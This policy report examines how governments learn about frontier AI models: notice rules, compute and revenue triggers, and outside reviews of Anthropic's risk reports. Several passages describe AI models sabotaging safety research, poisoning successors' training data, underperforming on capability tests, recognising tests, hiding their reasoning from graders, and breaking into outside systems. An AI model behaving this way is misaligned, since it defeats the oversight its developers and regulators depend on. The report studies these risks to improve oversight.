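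Companies will probably be more likely to refuse testing when they expect a model to do badly or are in a hurry to beat a rival. Officials could therefore test dozens of models and still know least about the most worrying one. A refusal is a warning, but officials may not recognise it if they have never heard of the model, and neither AISI's nor CAISI's agreements are known to require companies to disclose every new model.

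Officials need no permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own computers. Nobody can restrict or remove officials' access to such models, so the tests can be as thorough as they like. But testing can begin only after the weights are published, when the developer can no longer recall other people's copies.

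## The case for notice during training and internal use

Officials cannot ask to test a model they do not know exists. Supporters of earlier notice argue that a government that first learns of a frontier model on its release date is already late. Thieves can copy a model's weights before its release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort a company's safety research, plant vulnerabilities in its code or poison the training data of its successors. Poisoned data could harm the public even if the company never released the model that poisoned it.

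The break-ins of summer 2026, which began in internal tests, partly support the argument. No federal agency had advance visibility into one of them, according to Rep. George Whitesides' office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Knowing that the model existed would not by itself have prevented that break-in, but officials could have asked how the company kept its tests away from real networks.

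### The federal reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers report on their largest models during training. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Wilfully refusing such a demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so the duty was compulsory, unlike CAISI's voluntary agreements.

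Section 4.2 of the order covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making biological weapons easier for non-experts to build. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about:

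- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was supposed to write guidance on these tests. In the meantime, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. These topics were closer to tail risk than those in China's filing tests, but the order did not require companies to run the tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that. In January 2024, companies still had no common standard to meet (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety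 test reports under Defense Production Act*).

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, carried out the order. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

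Under the proposal, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the order's three subjects and on anything else about safety or national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. After its last large training run, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

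If the developer in the January-to-May example had planned its January run by the previous autumn, it would have had to tell BIS by 15 October. Officials could then have asked about security before training began.

The public could comment on BIS's proposed rule until 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so no company ever had to send it a quarterly notice.

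The government therefore appears to have received one round of survey answers under the order. BIS confirmed that it had collected information, but did not publish the answers or name the companies. The Defense Production Act bars BIS from disclosing such material unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

BIS wrote in the proposed rule that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so any model above it in the survey answers was probably still in training or only planned. BIS also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier, though BIS may have kept it vague to protect the companies. No public evidence shows that the survey revealed a severe risk, and one survey is not enough to tell whether regular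 reporting would have revealed one.

The duty's legal basis made it easy to cancel. At a U.S. House hearing, one member complained that the president had used emergency powers that Congress never meant for regulating AI, and that companies had to hand over "highly sensitive proprietary data". BIS had argued that the armed forces would need to know which models were safe and secure enough to build into military equipment. This is a reasonable argument for asking about reliability, but an indirect justification for asking whether a model might escape its developer's control. A statute written for that purpose would not need the military argument, and a new president could not revoke it without Congress.

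In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, asked the White House to use the same Act again to have companies report on cyber risks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary framework instead.

### California's summaries of internal risk

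SB 53 is the only American law now in force that requires developers to report regularly on internal use, and New York's equivalent starts in January 2027. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes SB 53's requirement that a large developer send the office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

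Because of the word "any", the clause requires a developer to summarize the assessments it has made, but not to make a new one each quarter. Elsewhere, the law requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal risks, and how they review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively". The developer therefore decides when internal use counts as extensive and which dangers to examine, limited only by the commitments in its own framework.

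Kwon and Casper also describe how a model's assessment can go out of date. Suppose a company assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it daily on company data and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to meet the company's own test for a new disclosure. Cal OES would receive a summary of the January assessment, without the data behind it.

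People outside the companies and the state cannot easily judge how useful these summaries have been, and the annual report that Cal OES must produce starting in 2027 does not have to cover them.

### European models that are not yet on the market

The European Commission should hear about a large model early through its notification rule, but it may learn little more until the Model Report is due at release. Until then, Kwon and Casper note, officials mainly have the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents, which the Code requires throughout a model's life.

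Internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think that most models used for real work inside a company would qualify. On that reading, the developer in the example would arguably owe its Model Report in March, when its engineers start using the model, rather than May. But a recital alone cannot settle the matter, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the law's coverage of internal use "an open question".

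### Reporting how much of the research AI does

Developers now use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models but has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help. OpenAI also says it has not reached that point, but reports that its agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that observers disagree about whether such work is the start of a runaway feedback loop or something more mundane.

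Outsiders have to guess at much of what happens during training and internal use. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison looked at an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's daily AI spending rose from roughly $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that staff had gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a regulator with the same figures could have noticed the change within weeks and asked about it, but Willison had only a chart that OpenAI chose to publish.

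In October, ARI proposed that companies tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had already set out a detailed scheme in August. The scheme would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, and an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated their research. ARI borrowed this timetable from the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator.

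The filings would mainly contain figures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to work that AI does autonomously, supplemented by estimates of how many hours of human labour the AI replaced. Companies would also report what share of the AI's output a human had examined, and whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge it. If companies reported only the share examined, they could count an engineer who approved hundreds of changes an hour as human oversight.

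One objection to every kind of company report is that a developer can disclose only what it knows. Reporting the share of logs reviewed partly answers this objection. In the January-to-May example, the company does not know what its March logs contain, but it can find out that nobody has read them. A quarterly filing that gave the share reviewed as zero would reveal that gap even if nobody had discovered the incident. No law now in force clearly requires companies to report this figure.

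The Whitesides bill, which Republican Pat Harrigan co-sponsors, would similarly let federal evaluators ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work completed without human review. But this power seems to depend on CAISI's testing agreements, so a company that signed none might avoid it. OpenAI also wants CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), but the company's blueprint would override state laws.

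| | First notice in the January-to-May example | What officials would learn about internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's proposed rule | The previous October, if the run was already planned | Answers to whatever BIS asked | Never took effect |
| California's SB 53 | The first summary after internal use begins in March | The developer's summary of any risk assessment | In force |
| EU AI Act and Code | January at the latest | General procedures, and any serious incident | In force, but its reach into internal use is disputed |
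| ARI's August proposal | The first quarterly filing, or within four business days of a material change | How much research AI does, and how much of it humans check | Proposal |

### Secrets, false alarms and the size of a run

Companies have good reasons to keep this information from competitors. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing use could reveal a new training run well before release. They add that news of one company shifting its computers towards internal research could push rivals to do the same. A misaligned model might also learn from published details how to evade its safeguards, they say. They recommend publishing only general summaries and giving the rest to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would address most of the commercial objection, but it would put several companies' secrets in one government office. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely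 sensitive" and asked the public how to store it.

False alarms would be common, because most large training runs presumably cause no disaster. How much harm they do depends on how officials respond. BIS's notice would not have halted any training runs, and BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

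Requiring notice has a greater downside if a notice can lead to a ban. ARI, which wants more reporting, complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier releases without specifying its criteria. A developer who believed this would have reason to delay reporting a change or argue that it was not "material". To reassure companies, ARI says no one would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. But it also proposes emergency powers to halt development, and officials could presumably learn of the emergency from a filing.

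Size alone is also a poor measure of danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* says dangerous abilities can appear "unpredictably and undetected" during development. This is a good objection to a system that requires nothing beyond notice. But BIS planned to use size only to decide whom to question, which needs a much less accurate measure.

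### Cloud and chip companies as a cross-check

A government that relies on developers to report their own training runs needs a way to detect unreported ones. Large runs need enormous clusters, whose owners and suppliers keep their own records. Executive Order 14110 required reports on both large training runs and large clusters, which BIS could have compared. Even at 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster just large enough to be reported could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for three reportable runs. If a company had such a cluster to itself and reported no large training runs, officials could ask what the cluster was for.

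The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report and name any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to make foreign resellers pass on the same information. The rule relied on a separate emergency power over foreign cyberattacks, so it did not cover American developers renting American computers. The department drafted a rule in January 2024 but appears not to have finalized it.

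Cloud reports would work best for a developer that rents computers from another company. Google trains on its own computers, so its cluster report would come from the same company as its training notice. Chip makers could provide more independent evidence from their sales records, but Google also designs its own chips. A busy cluster may be training a new model, serving customers or running thousands of copies of an unreleased model on internal research. To tell these uses apart, officials would need the customer's usage records as well as the cluster's size.

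## Which developers must disclose: compute, revenue and capability triggers

A disclosure law needs a trigger, which is a test for deciding which developers it covers. Most of these laws start with the amount of computing a company used to train its model. Three American states also consider the company's revenue, and in a few regimes coverage depends on what the model can do or whether the public can use it. The choice of trigger matters for tail risk because a developer that falls outside it may not have to tell officials anything, even if its model is as dangerous as those the law covers.

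### What each trigger measures

The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a company can estimate how much a model will use before training ends, and usually before it starts, because chips and electricity have to be reserved well ahead. Compute also roughly indicates what the model will be able to do, since models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. And because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most companies without anyone having to examine them. But two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities if one company had better data or methods.

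A revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance, and officials can check it against a company's accounts. Revenue has little to do with danger, so lawmakers can change the threshold without learning anything new about AI. In September 2025 California raised its threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this change among the concessions to opponents.

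A capability trigger tracks danger most directly. A government worried about AI-designed pathogens can cover the models that are good at designing them, whatever those models cost to train. But somebody must test a model to find out whether the rule applies, and by then the company's staff may have been using it for weeks. The test can also give the wrong result if the testers have too little time or the model deliberately underperforms.

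| Regime | Training compute | Revenue | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The Commission can designate other models |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, for the heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | A link to New York; universities exempt for academic research |
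| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None | Further criteria in a government decree |
| US framework of June 2026 (voluntary) | None | None | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| China's generative AI filing | None | None | A service to the public in China that can sway opinion or mobilise people |

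The US framework is the only regime in the table that relies on capability alone. Its tests are classified and the White House has not published the framework, so *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown in October. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. It also means that a developer may have to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold, and nothing requires the developer to ask.

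### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

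The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give this formula for some "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of theirs at a time, and for those P should be the number of active parameters.

Suppose the developer in the January-to-May example trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

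That is six times the EU's threshold but 60 per cent of California's. If the model had 2 trillion parameters in total, an engineer who mistakenly used that figure for P would get 2.4 × 10^26 and conclude that the model exceeded California's threshold too.

The company then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts. California counts these too. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "material modifications". The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crossed California's threshold when the reinforcement learning was four-fifths complete.

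California's SB 53 may apply to the company well before that moment, because the law also covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. The company would be a frontier developer from January if it had planned both stages from the start, but arguably only from March if it decided then to add the reinforcement learning. Two companies could therefore train identical models on the same dates and come under the law two months apart. To find out what a company had intended, an investigator would have to look at its computing budget.

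Officials can check a developer's compute figure against its hardware. The Commission's second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a developer estimates that the first stage of training took 6 × 10^25 operations. With 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of their peak, that stage would take about 35 days. If the developer had kept the same chips busy with training for four months, its estimate would look much too low.

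The general rule in the European Commission guidelines is to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It can leave out the computing used for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download. It can also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach the new one.

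A company's compute estimate has to be accurate only to within 30 per cent. A developer could estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith, and so report nothing, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission does expect developers below the threshold to keep tracking their totals during training. The margin is generous, but it matters only for models near the threshold, which is not thought to be the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

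### Efficient models and a fixed line

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their best closed models, so outsiders rely on estimates, many of them from the research group Epoch AI. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Those two models fit the idea that capability rises with compute, but GPT-5 fits it less well. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5, because it had put more effort into the later stages of training.

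China's DeepSeek is a harder case for the thresholds. It reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and 3 per cent of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, yet officials relying on either compute threshold would not have identified it.

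Such cases should become more common. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53's limited scope but warns that a fixed threshold will gradually stop matching the capability it is meant to capture, since training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. If that pace continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today (California's threshold) would need only 10^25 (the EU's threshold) after about four and a half years.

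Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more models cross the same compute threshold. A legal analysis on JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Many of those 200 will presumably be unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable new models while covering ordinary ones, and raising or lowering it makes one of those errors worse.

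A developer can make a finished model more capable at run time by letting it reason for longer, giving it better tools or running many copies on one task. None of this adds to the training compute total, and no trigger in the table counts it. A model that seemed harmless in a short test could become dangerous when someone uses a hundred times more compute on each answer, without any change in its legal status.

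### Distilled and borrowed models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, notes that a student can rival its teacher with far less training compute, and warns that developers could bypass SB 53 by distilling a large teacher into a small model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the same company trains both models and the teacher exceeds the threshold, the company is still a frontier developer and keeps its duties for the teacher, but the public may lose a transparency report on the student, which is the model people actually use. If a different company trains the student on the teacher's answers, that company may fall outside the law entirely.

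Curl reads SB 53 as counting the compute used to train the original model, so a company that makes small changes to someone else's very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer. His example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and has well over $500 million in revenue. If Airbnb adapted a Qwen model for customer service, and the original had used enough compute, California might require the company to have a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Airbnb might be unable to find out whether the requirement applies, because Alibaba did not disclose the compute it used to train Qwen.

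Under the opposite reading, a company counts only the compute it adds itself, so application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could build on open-weight models and offer abilities close to the frontier with little oversight.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies another's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the first-stage model in the example, the limit is 2 × 10^25. Another company that added the 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would exceed it, while one that tuned the model to answer customers' questions would be far below it. If the modifier can't find out the original training compute, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25.

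The one-third rule spares Airbnb, but it handles one kind of tail risk badly, because stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little computing. The Commission calls the rule only "indicative" and says the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could therefore still hold a company responsible for a small but dangerous modification, though an anonymous individual who posts altered weights online is unlikely to notify it.

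### Foreign developers and rich start-ups

The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A foreign developer can avoid them by clearly excluding Europe from the model's distribution. Responsibility then passes to whichever company builds the model into a product and brings that product to the European market. California's law has no such territorial test, according to Gluck, while New York's covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Neither law gives American officials much practical power over a developer with no staff, offices or customers in the United States.

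A company can also be at the frontier with almost no sales. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at about $32 billion, though it had no product on the market. If such a company trained a model with 10^27 operations, it would have only the lighter duties in California. It would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise the risks of internal use, even though a company without a product uses its models only internally.

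The threshold is also based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that first passed $500 million during 2026 would not take on the full duties until January 2027. Revenue is a poor guide to whether a company can afford to comply, since a start-up that can pay for a training run above 10^26 can probably also pay someone to write a safety report. A threshold based on AI development spending would better separate rich start-ups from poor ones, and ARI's proposal for quarterly filings includes one.

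### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defends it as a first filter, which is also how BIS planned to use it. Compute suits that role because a developer can measure it cheaply and early, and outsiders can check it. It is not suited to deciding what a developer should do next, for which regulators could use tests and other evidence.

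By that standard, the EU relies too heavily on its threshold. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the full set of systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. Those duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer has to show, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or otherwise poses no systemic risk. Good safeguards don't help its case, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

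The standard for "most advanced" rises as the field advances, so providers of models just above 10^25 should find it easier each year to qualify for an exception. But the AI Office still has to read every application. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The law requires the Commission to change the figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

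Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the office's workload, but it would also exclude models trained more efficiently. A better remedy might be to keep the low threshold for the notice, which takes a developer little effort, and use a second test to decide which developers must meet the other requirements. Heim and Koessler's argument gives some support to this approach, though the Act would need to be amended to separate the notice from the other requirements.

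California cannot adjust its threshold quickly either. The March 2025 draft of the state's frontier AI report, quoted by the law firm BCLP, called for thresholds that were "flexible and readily updated". Under the law as passed, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead that the law should pick out companies, for instance by how much they spend on AI research and development, and then look at how those companies behave.

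Many of these risks depend more on the company than on any single model. A company has one security team guarding all its weights and one set of rules for internal use, and it may have dozens of versions of a model in use at any time. A rule that applies to companies doesn't require anyone to decide whether the latest version is a new model, or which compute counts toward a distilled model's total. It would also cover a company whose progress came from using more compute at run time.

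A rule based on AI spending would miss a small group that built one very dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying an open-weight one. It would also need a definition of AI spending that accountants could apply to a company like Amazon, which has many other businesses. Large companies might move spending between categories to stay below the threshold, though billions of dollars in spending seem harder to manipulate than a disputed estimate of FLOP.

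SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based rules. A single model can bring a company under the law, but the framework the company must then produce applies to all its frontier models and covers internal use. Curl would move the law further towards regulating companies by counting the original model's compute but limiting "frontier developer" to firms with a substantial business in developing AI. This definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The Carnegie report on SB 53 also treats which companies to cover as one of the decisions still open to California as it implements the law.

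### The power to designate

The Commission can cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek's by designating it individually. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory notes, describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel.

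Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The criteria include compute, the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so it could designate a model whose danger comes from how people run it. The law also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. That number is a sensible measure of how far a fault could spread, but it does not measure the harm that a single user could do, such as making a weapon with the model's help.

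A developer must comply as soon as the Commission informs it of such a designation, and can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must also keep a public list of all models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. The list would show which of a company's models the Commission treats as frontier models. No American law in the table requires an equivalent list.

The power depends on the Commission's knowledge of models below the threshold, whose developers have no duty to notify it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat compute as the only reason for a notice, whether it was used in the original training or in a large modification. Officials can consult public benchmarks or run their own tests once a model is on the market, but they would probably need a tip from an employee to learn about a small, capable model in internal use. Work on the systemic-risk criteria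 may also be delayed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria down the list.

### Evidence for choosing a trigger

AISI and CAISI have tested dozens of models and could help settle part of this argument by comparing each model's training compute with its results on biological and cyber tests. They could then count the models below 10^25 or 10^26 operations that showed dangerous abilities and those above that showed none. If there were only a few exceptions, that would favour keeping compute as the filter and designating by name the dangerous models it misses. If models below the threshold often showed dangerous abilities, governments would need to test more widely or regulate by company. The agencies could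 also rerun the tests with ten or a hundred times more computing for each answer. If small models then caught up with large ones, training compute would work poorly even as a filter.

Agreement between testers is the useful evidence for judging a capability trigger. If two competent teams examine the same model and disagree about whether it meets the trigger, the trigger is too unreliable to be the basis for legal duties, however well it fits the danger in principle.

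The known incidents give some support to rules for companies. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems because of a misconfigured test environment, and its biological-weapons filters were missing from a contractor platform. Both were failures in how the company operated. But almost any trigger would cover companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI, so their incidents are of little help in deciding where to set the threshold for other developers.

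California will collect some evidence about its revenue threshold, because every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. If many reports come from companies below $500 million, there will be a strong case for giving them the heavier duties too. The compute threshold is harder to check. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26 operations but doesn't require it, so the state may get the least information about the models its threshold excludes.

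## Do developers' own reports reveal the worst risks?

Even when a law makes a company report, the company picks the tests, words the results and decides what to leave out. People who trust these reports argue that fines and bad publicity keep companies honest, because a leak or a later accident can expose anything they hide. Sceptics reply that a company can mislead without saying anything false. Outside reviewers have compared several of Anthropic's reports with fuller private versions, which gives some evidence. But most of the evidence concerns Anthropic alone, which is probably one of the more forthcoming companies.

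### METR's review of the misalignment claim

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one that it used only internally. In the longest argument, on misalignment, Anthropic asks whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation might make a later catastrophe more likely by tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. It rated this risk "low". A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the rating was "very low" six months earlier.

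In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the rating on behalf of METR. They read the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they had no other company data and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on their view that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave.

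The reviewers thought far less of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading the withheld examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Monitoring matters so much because several of Anthropic's eight claims depend on the first, which is that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without being noticed. Anthropic reasons that it has seen no severe misalignment and probably would have seen any, so there is probably none. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10 per cent chance of severe misalignment before anyone looked. If monitoring would catch it nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If monitoring would catch it only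 half the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. A reader of the public version could therefore have underestimated the risk several-fold without Anthropic having stated anything untrue.

METR's agreement also goes out of date quickly. If the risk was low because the models could not do much damage, the conclusion becomes less reliable as models become more capable. The review came out more than three months after the date the report covers, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

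### Right answers, weak evidence

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a pilot in October 2025 and completed four more reviews in 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the claim | METR's main objection |
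|---|---|---|---|
| March | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Broadly agreed | The model may recognise tests, which would weaken the assessment of its alignment |
| May | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, because of other evidence | A weak staff survey, with one answer miscounted |
| October | Low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models | Agreed, as a best guess | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
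| November | Low risk from automated research | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The May review is the most instructive. Anthropic had asked some of its staff how they used the model and treated their answers as evidence that it could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. An official who had only Anthropic's report would not have had good reason to believe its conclusion, even though it was right.

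If the risk really was low each time METR agreed with Anthropic, these cases don't show what Anthropic would have reported if the risk had been high, which is what a government most needs to know.

The November review gives the clearest example of how wording can mislead. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

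The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the earlier rate of progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated about two for October, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's public sentence matched METR's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was the most useful part because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

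Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's assessment made its work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. That is a reasonable reason to withhold data about how the company trains its models, but a weaker reason to omit a sentence expressing doubt, since a rival could learn very little from it.

### What Anthropic volunteered

The same August report supports the more trusting side. Besides the gap in its biological-weapons filters, Anthropic described several of its own mistakes and risky practices. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had put grading pressure on its models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It had also run unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and without monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is usually a severe critic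 of the company's safety work, reviews these disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report* and argues that the company did not have to make them.

Admissions like these are good evidence, because a company has little to gain by inventing a failure of its own monitoring. But they don't show that liability works. California requires summaries of a developer's risk assessments, but that duty doesn't clearly compel a company to list its training mistakes. The law may have helped indirectly, because once Anthropic knew that its filters had a gap, continuing to describe them as complete could have been a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A less candid company could have closed the gap, said nothing about the past and probably stayed within the law.

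Anthropic has been less candid elsewhere. After its models broke into outside systems, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked the systems they found there, which was the behavior relevant to loss of control.

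### Comparing companies

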